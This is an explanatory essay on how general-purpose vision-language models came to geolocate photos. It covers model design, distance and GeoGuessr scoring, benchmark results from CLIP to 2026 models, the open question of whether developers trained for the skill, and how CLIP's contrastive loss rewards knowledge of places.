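# Photo geolocation as an unplanned ability of general-purpose AI models

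## General-purpose vision models, photo geolocation and dual use

Photo geolocation means working out where someone took a photo from what the picture shows, without GPS data or other metadata. Sometimes a road sign gives the location, but more often the evidence is indirect, such as the script on a shopfront, the side of the road that cars drive on, or the colour of the soil. Players of the online game GeoGuessr use these clues to mark on a world map where they think a Google Street View scene is. Journalists and other investigators use them to locate news footage and check whether it shows what its publisher claims.

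Engineers have also built software to work out where photos were taken. More recently, general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data to do many tasks, have turned out to be good at this too, although it was never the stated aim of their training.

### Inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a common design with three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small network called a projector then converts each embedding into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, which developers first train on text alone, processes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence, as if the patches were tokens (words or pieces of words).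 *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the encoder's output for an image x as V = f(x) and the projector's output as P(V), which the language model receives followed by the text tokens.

The language model therefore never receives the pixels. Anything it infers about a place must come from the numbers the encoder produces or from what it learned about the world in training.

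The parts differ greatly in size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family of VLMs. The flagship has 235 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and roughly 400 million of them, well under one per cent, are in its vision encoder. The projector, which the Qwen Team call a merger, compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. Additional mergers take features from three levels of the encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model, so that fine visual detail can reach the language model by more than one route.

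Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from large collections of web text and images. Qwen3-VL began with an encoder and a language model that were both already pretrained. The Qwen Team first froze both and trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained the whole model on about a trillion tokens, a second trillion with longer inputs, and a final 100 billion with very long ones.

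Post-training follows, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. For Qwen3-VL, these included long written-out chains of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes three rounds of reinforcement learning for another VLM: perception tasks such as detecting and counting objects, then science and mathematics problems with checkable answers, then a broad mix of questions about images. The perception round trains the model to "localize" things, which here means only finding them within the picture.

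*GRE Suite* (2025) credits post-training with improving models' responses, instruction following and reasoning. If that is right, a model's knowledge of what places look like should come mainly from pretraining, and its skill at reasoning from clues to a location mainly from post-training. This split is plausible but uncertain, because pretraining data also contains many examples of people reasoning about places.

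### Measuring a guess

To test geolocation one needs photos with known coordinates. The tester removes the metadata, asks for a latitude and longitude, and computes the distance error: the kilometres between the guessed point and the true one. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, use the standard haversine formula for distance over the surface of a sphere:

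d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

Here φ and λ are latitude and longitude in radians, the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the true and guessed points, and r is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km.

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) mainly measures geolocation accuracy by median error, the distance from the true location within which half of the guesses fall. The mean is a poor substitute because a few guesses on the wrong continent can greatly increase it. The system that Haas and colleagues built, also called PIGEON, had a median error of 44 km and a mean error of 252 km on the same 5,000 Street View locations.

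Researchers also report the share of guesses that fall within a set distance of the true location. The usual distances are 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). These labels are approximate. If a model answers Brussels for a photo of Paris, the error is about 264 km, so the guess counts as correct at "country level" even though the country is wrong. For this reason, Grainge and colleagues separately count how often a model names the right country and the right city.

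Then there is the GeoGuessr score, which runs from 0 to 5,000. The company does not publish its rule, but Haas and colleagues reconstructed it from the game:

score = 5000 · e^(−d/1492.7)

with d in kilometres. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use 5000 · e^(−10d/D), where D is 14,916.862 km, the diagonal of the rectangle that encloses the game's world map. The two formulas are practically identical. In both, the score halves with roughly every 1,034 km.

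If a model places a photo of a Paris street in Lyon, 392 km away, the guess earns about 3,845 of 5,000 points, because e^(−392/1492.7) is about 0.769. That is a generous score for the wrong city in the wrong region. The guess counts as a hit at the 750 and 2,500 km thresholds and as a miss at 1, 25 and 200 km.

Close to the target, the score has the opposite fault: it hardly distinguishes good guesses from excellent ones. An error of 500 metres earns 4,998 points and an error of 5 km earns 4,983. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) raises this problem from the standpoint of Bellingcat, an organisation that investigates with openly available images and data. The difference matters a great deal to an investigator who has to identify the building in a video. The paper therefore adds a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which a tenfold improvement counts the same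 whether it is from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres.

Refusals complicate all of these measures. Mao and colleagues give a missing answer zero points and tell the models how the scoring works. Any guess earns more than zero, but some models still decline to answer. On 80 locations that the researchers picked themselves, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall and 4,324 on the ones it answered. The higher average may overstate the model's ability, since it may have declined the photos it found hard. But the overall average doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 can locate a photo, because it counts refusals as zeros.

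### Street View frames and social-media photos

Most test images come from either Street View or photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, and a model's results on one kind are weak evidence of how it will perform on the other.

Street View images are taken from the road, so they reliably show road markings, signs and verges, but many show nothing else. Coverage also has gaps. Mao and colleagues note that imagery is scarce or absent in mainland China and in much of Russia and Africa. A Street View location usually comes as a full panorama, though, and the extra directions help. When Haas and colleagues gave PIGEON four images covering the full circle instead of one image, its median error fell from 131 km to 61 km. Moving along the road seems to matter less, at least for the strongest models. In tests by Mao and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on championship GeoGuessr rounds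 when it could turn and zoom but not move.

A social-media photo is a single image, taken anywhere, of something someone chose to photograph, such as a famous square or a plate of food with half a menu behind it. These photos often contain legible text. Grainge and colleagues use a test set of 1,000 images chosen to resemble social-media posts, and about 85% of them contain writing. On a sample of that kind, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of its guesses within 1 km of the true location, but on street-level images from 225 countries it placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

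Test photos from photo-sharing sites raise a further difficulty because people keep photographing the same places. Haas and colleagues measured the share of test locations that lay more than 100 metres from every photo in a large Flickr collection used to train geolocation systems. The share was 92% for a Street View test set but between 23% and 42% for four Flickr-based test sets, so most of the Flickr test photos showed places that the training data already covered. A model trained on the open web very likely has a similar advantage. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports similar results on photos that postdate its models' training data. This is good evidence that the models were not recalling particular photos, but it does less to rule out familiarity with the places, because a new photo may show a bridge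 that appears in many older ones.

These differences also affect comparisons between models and people. Anthropic had no human results for its Flickr photos, so it used the errors of GeoGuessr players from 458 matches that Haas and colleagues had recorded. Those players saw Street View and could look around, which the models could not do. But GeoGuessr makes its rounds harder as a match goes on, which raises the players' errors, so it is not obvious whether the comparison favours the models or the people.

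### Three senses of "unplanned"

PIGEON's ability to locate photos was planned. Haas and colleagues divided the globe into cells and trained the system to pick the cell containing the photo, with partial credit for nearby cells. They collected 400,000 Street View images from 100,000 locations in GeoGuessr. For PIGEOTTO, a related system meant for ordinary photos, they used more than four million geotagged pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. They also generated captions to teach geography, such as "A photo I took in the region of Gauteng in South Africa."

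Yet both systems start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images without geolocation as a target. *GRE Suite* describes another hybrid, which takes a general VLM and trains it further on geolocation, first with worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The distinction between purpose-built and general-purpose therefore applies to each stage of training, and a single system can include both kinds of stage.

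Calling photo geolocation an unplanned ability of a model like Qwen3-VL can mean three things, and each can be true while the others are false.

One claim about the training objective is that no stage of training scored the model on how well it located photos. Training a model to predict the text accompanying an image still rewards it for predicting "Lisbon" when the caption contains that word, so an objective can reward knowledge of places without targeting location.

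A different claim is that nobody selected training examples for geolocation. Qwen3-VL is a useful example. The Qwen Team built a large "world knowledge" dataset around recognisable entities in more than a dozen categories, including landmarks. They replaced thin captions with descriptions written by a language model, which name the entity and describe its surroundings. They also added 29 languages to the model's text-recognition training. The stated purposes were recognising things and reading text, but recognising a landmark in effect locates the photo, and reading Georgian script narrows the search a good deal.

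Whether geolocation is unplanned in the data depends on how narrowly one describes the ability. Landmark recognition is hardly unplanned, since somebody deliberately chose the examples that teach a model which landmark is which. Those examples offer no comparable training for locating an unmarked road between two fields. A developer can collect a great deal of data that helps with geolocation and still truthfully say that it never collected data for that purpose.

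The remaining claim, that the developer did not expect the ability, depends on when the model was trained. By 2023, Haas and colleagues could already cite several groups that had applied CLIP to geolocation, along with OpenAI's own account of its early VLM, GPT-4V. A company that trains a VLM today has no grounds for surprise if the model can geolocate photos, even if geolocation played no part in its training objective or data selection.

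Much of the literature uses the word "emergent" without distinguishing between these claims. When Grainge and colleagues write that VLMs have emergent geolocation abilities "even without task-specific training", their claim is about the training objective, not about how the developers chose their data or what they expected. Outsiders can seldom check even the claim about the objective. As the same researchers point out, the makers of closed models disclose neither their training data nor how they filter it, and most makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also withhold the composition of their image data. For most of the strongest models, then, people believe the ability was unplanned largely because the developers haven't said otherwise. Developers could easily train for it deliberately, since distance errors are simple to compute automatically and therefore convenient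 for reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues offer their Street View environment for training as well as testing.

### One answer, two uses

Photo geolocation is dual-use, meaning that the same skill can serve legitimate and harmful ends. An investigator can check whether an online video shows an air strike on a particular town by working out the coordinates of a frame from the skyline and a row of shops. A man could use the same method to find the home of a woman who has been avoiding him, from a picture she posted of the view from her balcony.

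An investigator and a stalker get from picture to coordinates in the same way. They differ in who they are and what they do next, and the image may give no hint of either. They also need similar accuracy, since a guess within 200 km is of little use to either and both need to narrow the location to within a few hundred metres. Military targeting draws on the same skill. Anthropic describes photos as a regular means of "fixing" a target, which means pinning a person or thing to a place and time.

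Builders of dedicated systems have responded by restricting access. Haas and colleagues named journalism among the benefits of their work, cited dual-use risks, and kept PIGEON's trained parameters private. Graylark Technologies, a US company, closed its photo-locating tool GeoSpy to the public after a press report; heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* mentions requests from stalkers. Graylark could withdraw GeoSpy without removing anything else its users relied on, because the tool was made to locate photos, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no separate geolocation product to withdraw.

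## How the ability grew, and whether anyone trained for it

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's researchers "noticed" while developing CLIP, the model that PIGEON's makers later started from, that it could recognise many places. CLIP also began to read text in images early in the project and got better at it as the work went on. Training rewarded CLIP only for matching images with their captions, so neither skill was a target.

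### CLIP and Country211

The researchers built a test called Country211 to measure what they had noticed. They started from YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million Flickr photos, and kept the 211 countries and territories with at least 300 GPS-tagged photos. They drew 200 photos from each for training and 100 for testing. A random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

CLIP can only measure how well an image fits a piece of text, so the researchers compared each photo with text naming each country and took the best fit as CLIP's guess. They call this "zero-shot" because CLIP gets no training on the task. Three versions of CLIP, from smallest to largest, got 16.9%, 20.2% and 24.0% of the photos right. A version with a large encoder of a different type got 32.7%. These scores are far above chance, even though the photos include whatever Flickr users happened to upload.

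In a second experiment, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict the country from the model's image features. This tests whether the features contain information about place, even if the model could not name the country unaided. Accuracy was 42.9% with one of the larger versions of CLIP, 22.2% with one of the largest conventional image classifiers in the comparison, and 11.9% with an older network trained only to sort pictures into a thousand object categories. So even features learned for classifying objects contain some information about countries, and CLIP's training on captions added a good deal more.

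Because Country211 was new, the researchers also ran CLIP on IM2GPS, an established set of 237 photos. This test requires coordinates, which CLIP cannot produce, so for each test photo they searched a million reference photos for the one with the most similar CLIP features and used its coordinates as the guess. The table compares the results with those of four systems that other researchers built specifically for geolocation between 2016 and 2018, showing the percentage of photos placed within each distance of the true location.

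| System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNs (2018) | 16.9 | 43.0 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| CPlaNet (2018) | 16.5 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| CLIP (2021) | 13.9 | 32.9 | 43.0 | 62.0 | 79.3 |
| Deep-Ret+ (2017) | 14.4 | 33.3 | 47.7 | 61.6 | 73.4 |
| PlaNet (2016) | 8.4 | 24.5 | 37.6 | 53.6 | 71.3 |

CLIP beat PlaNet at every distance and came close to CPlaNet at the longer ones. The test used only 237 photos, so the gap between CLIP and ISNs at 1 km is just seven photos. At 25 km the gap is ten percentage points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP performs about as well as several purpose-built systems but not as well as the best of the time. They also note that earlier systems had searched far more than a million images, so a larger reference collection might have helped CLIP.

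### The record since 2025

Later VLMs write out a latitude and longitude themselves. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them on 1,602 Street View images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries. For each city they picked a random point within 10 km and a random camera direction, so nobody had chosen the view for its clues. They told each model to act as a competitive GeoGuessr player, describe the useful details in the image and then commit to a guess.

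OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km. It named the right country for 84.5% of the images but the right city for only 14.2%. GPT-4o had a median error of 216 km, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 287 km and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 382 km. Among the open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL had an error of 475 km with 7 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.2 had an error of 712 km with 90 billion, so accuracy evidently didn't depend on size alone. The models all beat the human baseline of 3,737 km, but that came from eight volunteers with little or no experience of GeoGuessr, some of them the researchers.

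Jay and colleagues also let some models turn the camera and guess again. By the fifth guess, GPT-4o's mean error had fallen by 28% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 31%. But when GPT-4o received ten reverse image search results from Google Lens, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km. The researchers attributed the increase to irrelevant results.

Later in 2025, Grainge and colleagues tested 25 VLMs on four test sets, including IM2GPS, so their results can be compared with CLIP's. GPT-4.1 placed 23.2% of the IM2GPS photos within 1 km without using a reference collection, against 13.9% for CLIP and 16.9% for the best of the older specialists. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4.1 having seen the photos in training, since IM2GPS dates from 2008 and its photos had probably been on the web for years before OpenAI trained the model.

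OpenAI's models improved almost entirely on the street scenes, which had few obvious clues. The share of street scenes placed within 100 km rose from 4.0% for GPT-4 Turbo to 6.2% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for GPT-4.1. The share of social-media photos placed within 1 km barely changed, at 60% for GPT-4 Turbo, 57% for GPT-4o and 61% for GPT-4.1.

These street-scene figures are hard to reconcile with those of Jay and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o placed half of its guesses within 216 km. Some of the difference comes from the photos, since Jay and colleagues sampled around cities of at least 50,000 people, while the other set also includes rural areas. The prompts also differed. Jay and colleagues asked the model to describe the clues before guessing, while Grainge and colleagues asked for a complete answer in a fixed data format.

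The test format can greatly affect the results. In the tests by Grainge and colleagues, two sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 placed none of the social-media photos within 1 km, but their figures are identical in every column, which suggests a fault in the test more than a real lack of ability. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* reports that McAfee, a security company, got a very different result. When asked for the city and country of more than 21,000 travel photos, the larger of those two models was right on 87%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 91%. McAfee has security products to sell, and travel photos from public image collections are about as easy as the task gets, but a model that can do this has learned something about where places are.

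Comparisons with skilled people are more recent. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked some of the world's best GeoGuessr players, including the reigning champion, to write down how they reasoned about 500 scenes from the game. Gemini and GPT-5 rivalled the experts at predicting the location but were much worse at explaining which details in the image supported the prediction.

Anthropic ran the largest of these tests in September 2026, on 6,000 photos from YFCC100M, the collection Country211 came from. Its researchers removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest by continent. The five models had no search or other tools. Four were Anthropic's own, and the fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

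| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 got within 1 km of the target 1.7 times as often.

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photos. Its human figures are the GeoGuessr results described earlier, with medians of 151 km for the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. GPT-4.1's accuracy depended so much on the test set that a fourfold gap between medians on different photos could come from the photos themselves. GeoRC is better evidence that models have caught up with experts, because its human players and models saw the same scenes.

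Postma and Ramalho's test for Bellingcat avoids another weakness of the Flickr and Street View sets by using 52 photos that had never appeared online. The photos were harder than those in Bellingcat's earlier rounds, and the test accepted only one set of coordinates per photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 photos within 1 km of the correct location, and the top performers placed more than half within 25 km. None came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

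Ten out of 52 is 19%, which is similar to Anthropic's figures for its stronger models. With so few photos, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. Like Anthropic's check with newer photos, the test suggests that models don't need to have seen a photo before to locate it, but it's too small to rank models with similar scores.

### Whether anyone trained for it

Researchers often say that nobody trained general-purpose models to geolocate photos. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes James Hays, one of the creators of IM2GPS, as saying that vision-language models are good at geolocation "even when they're not trained to be good at it". Jay and colleagues write that the models they tested were not specifically trained for the task. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how the ability emerges "without explicit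 supervision" in models including Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. But outside researchers can't check this claim for models whose training data is secret.

CLIP shows that a model can learn to recognise places without anyone training it to do so, and it is still the best evidence for this claim. Its makers describe a training objective that does not include location. They also report finding the ability afterwards, and they had little apparent reason to make that up.

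To collect captioned images for training CLIP, Radford and colleagues searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, so they must have included many cities, regions and landmarks. The researchers wanted to cover as many visual concepts as possible and had no special interest in places, but they in effect searched for photos captioned with place names.

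One of OpenAI's side experiments comes close to testing, with published data, whether the ability depended on how the company selected its training data. OpenAI trained a small version of CLIP on only the 15 million or so YFCC100M photos that have English titles or descriptions. On Country211, the model named the right country for 5.2% of the photos, about eleven times chance. An identical model trained on an equally large sample of OpenAI's own data scored 5.3%. Ordinary captioned photos are therefore enough to produce some of the ability without OpenAI's data selection. Country211 comes from the same Flickr collection as the first model's training photos, which may have raised that model's score. The overlap can't have raised the second model's score by much, since that collection makes up only 3.7% of OpenAI's data.

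Of the 25 models that Grainge and colleagues tested, only IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter VLM from Hugging Face, has fully published training data. The data included Wikipedia and two large collections of web images and text, OBELICS and LAION. On average over the four test sets, IDEFICS named the right city 20.2% of the time and the right country 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on country. But it placed only 5% of the social-media photos within 1 km, partly because it often failed to give coordinates. Grainge and colleagues infer that this kind of web data provides some basis for geolocation. They do not report searching the data for photos paired with coordinates, although its publication makes that possible.

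Together, these results are good evidence that a model can recognise countries and many cities without targeted training. They are much weaker evidence that it can reach a median error of 37 km that way. The gap in accuracy between IDEFICS and the leading models might come from more and better general training, deliberate work on geolocation, or both.

Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot AI can all geolocate photos. This is some evidence that nobody trained for the ability, since some of these companies would probably not have bothered if it took special effort. The evidence is limited, though, because companies that watch the same benchmarks and use the same public data can easily end up making the same additions. YFCC100M, which has millions of GPS-tagged photos, is open to everyone, and Country211 has been available since 2021 as a ready-made test that comes with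 training photos.

The most discussed evidence for deliberate training is a forum post from the spring of 2025 about o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The poster sent o3 five landscape photos, each with only the unfinished sentence "This picture was taken". In three of the five trials, o3 took this as a request to work out the location. It also paid close attention to soil colour and vegetation, as GeoGuessr players do, and sometimes mentioned the game in its reasoning. The poster concluded that OpenAI had probably trained o3 explicitly on the task.

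The replies weakened this argument considerably. "This picture was taken" usually precedes a place or a date, so a model that had only learned how sentences continue would start guessing locations. Another user repeated the experiment and again got location guesses in three of five trials, but got none in five trials with the words "Here is a picture". GPT-4o-mini, which was less likely to have been specially trained, behaved much like o3 when given the original wording. The poster then ran 175 trials with o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, using seven prompts, and found that the wording made a large difference. He added that o3 might simply have been captioning the photo.

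A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of how it was trained. Talreja and colleagues found that many VLMs explain their predictions badly even when the predictions are right. If a model's comments about soil and vegetation don't reliably show how it reached its answer, they are even less reliable as evidence of how it acquired the skill. Pretraining alone could teach a model this vocabulary, since many GeoGuessr players explain their reasoning online.

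A model's tendency to offer locations is separate from its accuracy. A company could train a model to volunteer locations without making it any better at finding them, or improve its accuracy and then train it to withhold its answers. Even if the poster was right about o3's inclination to guess, that would not show where its accuracy came from.

The better reason for doubt is that deliberate training would cost little and nobody outside the company would see it. Anthropic attributes the improvement from Opus 5 to the Mythos models to better knowledge of the world and better vision. In its example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. A better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Opus 5, which answered Melbourne, and Sonnet 5, which answered Wellington. The example convincingly illustrates what better knowledge can do, but a model trained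 on millions of photos labeled with their locations would also be expected to recognize an obscure pub. It therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from better general abilities or from deliberate training.

CLIP's training objective did not target geolocation, so in that sense the ability was unplanned. It was plausibly unplanned in the VLMs of 2024 and 2025 too. Their weakness on street scenes supports this, because a company training for geolocation would probably have used street imagery, which is plentiful and comes with exact coordinates. Whether anyone trained the strongest models of 2026 for geolocation is an open question.

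A developer could settle whether its own model was trained for geolocation by disclosing whether any stage of training scored answers by their distance from a true location, and whether anyone added photos paired with coordinates or place names to teach geolocation. Failing that, it could let an outside group test saved copies of the model from successive stages of training. If nearly all the accuracy is present at the end of pretraining, reinforcement learning on geolocation cannot explain it. If the error falls sharply during post-training, and more than on other visual tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, targeted training becomes the likely explanation. The test would have to bring out the full ability of the earlier copies, because a model fresh from pretraining often doesn't follow instructions.

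Researchers could search the training data of an open model like IDEFICS for geolocation exercises, remove any they found, retrain the model and see whether it could still geolocate photos. This would be expensive for a large model, but the small CLIP experiment shows that a modest version of this test can be informative.

### Whether the growth was sudden

Grainge and colleagues use "emergent" for an ability that appears without task-specific training, but in research on language models the word often refers to a jump in ability as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes and then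 improved steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. If a five-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, and errors in the digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95%, 77%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When the researchers rescored models' arithmetic answers with a measure that gives partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

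The share of guesses within 1 km is also an all-or-nothing measure. If a model's error on a photo falls from 400 km to 4 km, its score doesn't change. How much this distorts the measured progress depends on how widely the errors are spread, and one can calculate the distortion for a simple case.

Distance errors range from metres to thousands of kilometres, so it makes sense to use their logarithms. Assume that the base-10 logarithm of the error in kilometres follows a normal distribution, with a mean of log₁₀ m, where m is the median error, and a standard deviation σ. Then

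share within 1 km = Φ(−log₁₀ m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take Sonnet 5's median of 384 km and Mythos Preview's of 37 km. Their logarithms are 2.58 and 1.57. If σ is 1, the share within 1 km rises from Φ(−2.58), which is 0.5%, to Φ(−1.57), which is 5.8%. That is a twelvefold increase, and on a chart it would look as though the ability had come from nowhere. If σ is 2.2, the same change in the median raises the share from 12% to 24%, so it only doubles.

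Anthropic reports 9.9% and 23.7%, which is close to the second case. These results give little support to the idea that a hidden skill suddenly crosses the 1 km threshold, since even Sonnet 5, the model with the lowest share, placed about one photo in ten within a kilometre.

The normal distribution is only a convenience here. With a median of 384 km and σ at 2.2, it implies that about a fifth of the guesses miss by more than 20,000 km, and no two points on Earth are that far apart. More realistically, a model sometimes recognises the actual place and makes a tiny error, and sometimes relies on general clues, such as vegetation or the style of the houses, and misses by hundreds or thousands of kilometres. This mixture produces a wide spread.

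If that's right, the median can jump as well. Suppose a model is off by 10 km on every photo it recognises and by 500 km on all the others. If it recognises 45% of the photos, its median error is 500 km. If its successor recognises 55%, the median falls to 10 km, a fiftyfold improvement from recognising one more photo in every ten. The average of the logarithms, converted back to kilometres, falls only from 86 km to 58 km. This is a good argument for a logarithmic score like Bellingcat's. It is also a reason for some caution about the drop from 181 km for Opus 5 to 37 km for Mythos Preview, since the share within 1 km rose only from 18.0% to 23.7%.

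CLIP again provides the clearest evidence that the ability grew with model size. Accuracy on Country211 rose from 16.9% to 20.2% to 24.0% across three successive versions. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's performance over their whole set of tests improved smoothly and predictably with the computing power used in training. All three versions were already far above chance, so their scores don't show how the ability began. The older object classifier's score of 11.9% suggests that the ability did not appear suddenly.

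Growth over time is harder to judge because the test photos keep changing. The median error was 183 km for o1 on Street View images and 181 km for Opus 5 on Flickr photos almost two years later, but because the photos differ, these similar figures don't show that there was no improvement. On a single set of photos, IM2GPS, the share placed within 1 km rose from 8.4% for PlaNet in 2016 to 13.9% for CLIP in 2021 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, which looks like steady progress.

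Investigators who used the models had a different impression. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, who said in April 2025 that language models had "improved dramatically" at geolocation since Bellingcat's last test in 2023. This can be consistent with gradual growth, because tests two years apart will show a large change even if it came in small steps. Investigators also need a precise location, so a small improvement can matter a lot to them if it makes an estimate precise enough to use. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about whether an ability was predictable, and it doesn't rule out practical thresholds like this one.

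Newer models were not always better. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high clearly won Bellingcat's tests in June 2025, but two months later the newer GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking placed a Dutch beach in France. Only Google's AI Mode correctly identified it as Noordwijk. Grainge and colleagues found a similar decline from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which placed 60% of the social-media photos within 1 km, to Claude Sonnet 4, which placed 48%. Such declines would be less surprising if geolocation changed as a side effect of other work than if developers were training for it and checking the results.

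## How learning from captioned web images teaches a model where places are

OpenAI trained CLIP only to match photos with their captions, so whatever it learned about places must come from that training. It probably learned about them because people who post photos online often write where they took them, and a model that recognises the place can find the right caption more easily. VLMs learn from similar material, but they predict the words of a text instead of picking the right caption from a set.

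How much captions can teach depends on how often they name a place. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, examined English captions from three collections that developers commonly use for training: DataComp, Conceptual Captions 12M and a cleaned version of LAION. They took up to a million captions for each of 20 common words, such as "house", "road" and "beach". Google's Gemini then picked out any location and assigned it to a country using a database of place names. Between 42% and 45% of the captions gave a location. In LAION, the share was 83% for captions with the word "hotel", 63% for "house", 33% for "car" and 15% for "living room".

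These captions are not a random sample of the web, and captions with words like "hotel" and "island" are more likely to name a place, so the share of all captions that do may well be lower. But even if only a tenth of CLIP's 400 million captions named a place, that would still be 40 million photos labeled with a location.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn photos and captions into embeddings that one can compare directly. At each training step it receives a batch of N photos and their N captions, so every photo has one right caption and N − 1 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which for CLIP is the average of two parts:

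L = ½ (L₁ + L₂)

L₁ = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(s · uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · uᵢ·vⱼ) ]

L₂ = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ exp(s · uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · uⱼ·vᵢ) ]

Here uᵢ is the embedding of photo i and vⱼ is the embedding of caption j. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and measures how well the photo and caption match. The factor s sets how much a small difference in match counts. CLIP learns s during training, up to a cap of 100.

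The fraction in L₁ is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for photo i, out of all the captions in the batch. Its negative logarithm is zero if the model is certain and right, and grows as the probability falls. L₂ does the same for matching a caption to the photos. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A model that cannot tell the captions apart starts at a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4 nats.

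Suppose a batch contains four beach photos with the captions "A beach in Portugal", "A beach in Scotland", "A beach in Thailand" and "A beach in Brazil". A model that recognises beaches but not places can rule out the other 32,764 captions, but it can only give each of the remaining four a probability of ¼. Its loss on each photo is −ln ¼ = ln 4, about 1.39 nats. It can reduce this loss only by using information about location, not by getting better at recognising sand or waves.

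Even just learning that palm trees go with Thailand and Brazil lets the model narrow each photo down to two captions, which reduces the loss to ln 2, or 0.69. A small difference in fit also lowers the loss considerably. If s is at its cap of 100 and the cosine for the right caption is 0.02 higher than for the other three, that caption gets a probability of 71% and the loss falls to 0.34.

The formula also determines what the model learns from its mistakes. The correction to a photo's embedding points in the direction

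vᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to caption j for photo i. (This leaves aside the small adjustment that keeps the embedding at length one.) When the four beach captions each have a probability of ¼, the correction is the embedding of the right caption minus the average of all four. What the captions have in common, the beach, largely cancels out. What is left is the contribution of the place name, so training moves the photo towards "Portugal" and away from the other three countries. Over many such photos, the encoder can lower the loss only by finding visible features that go with Portugal.

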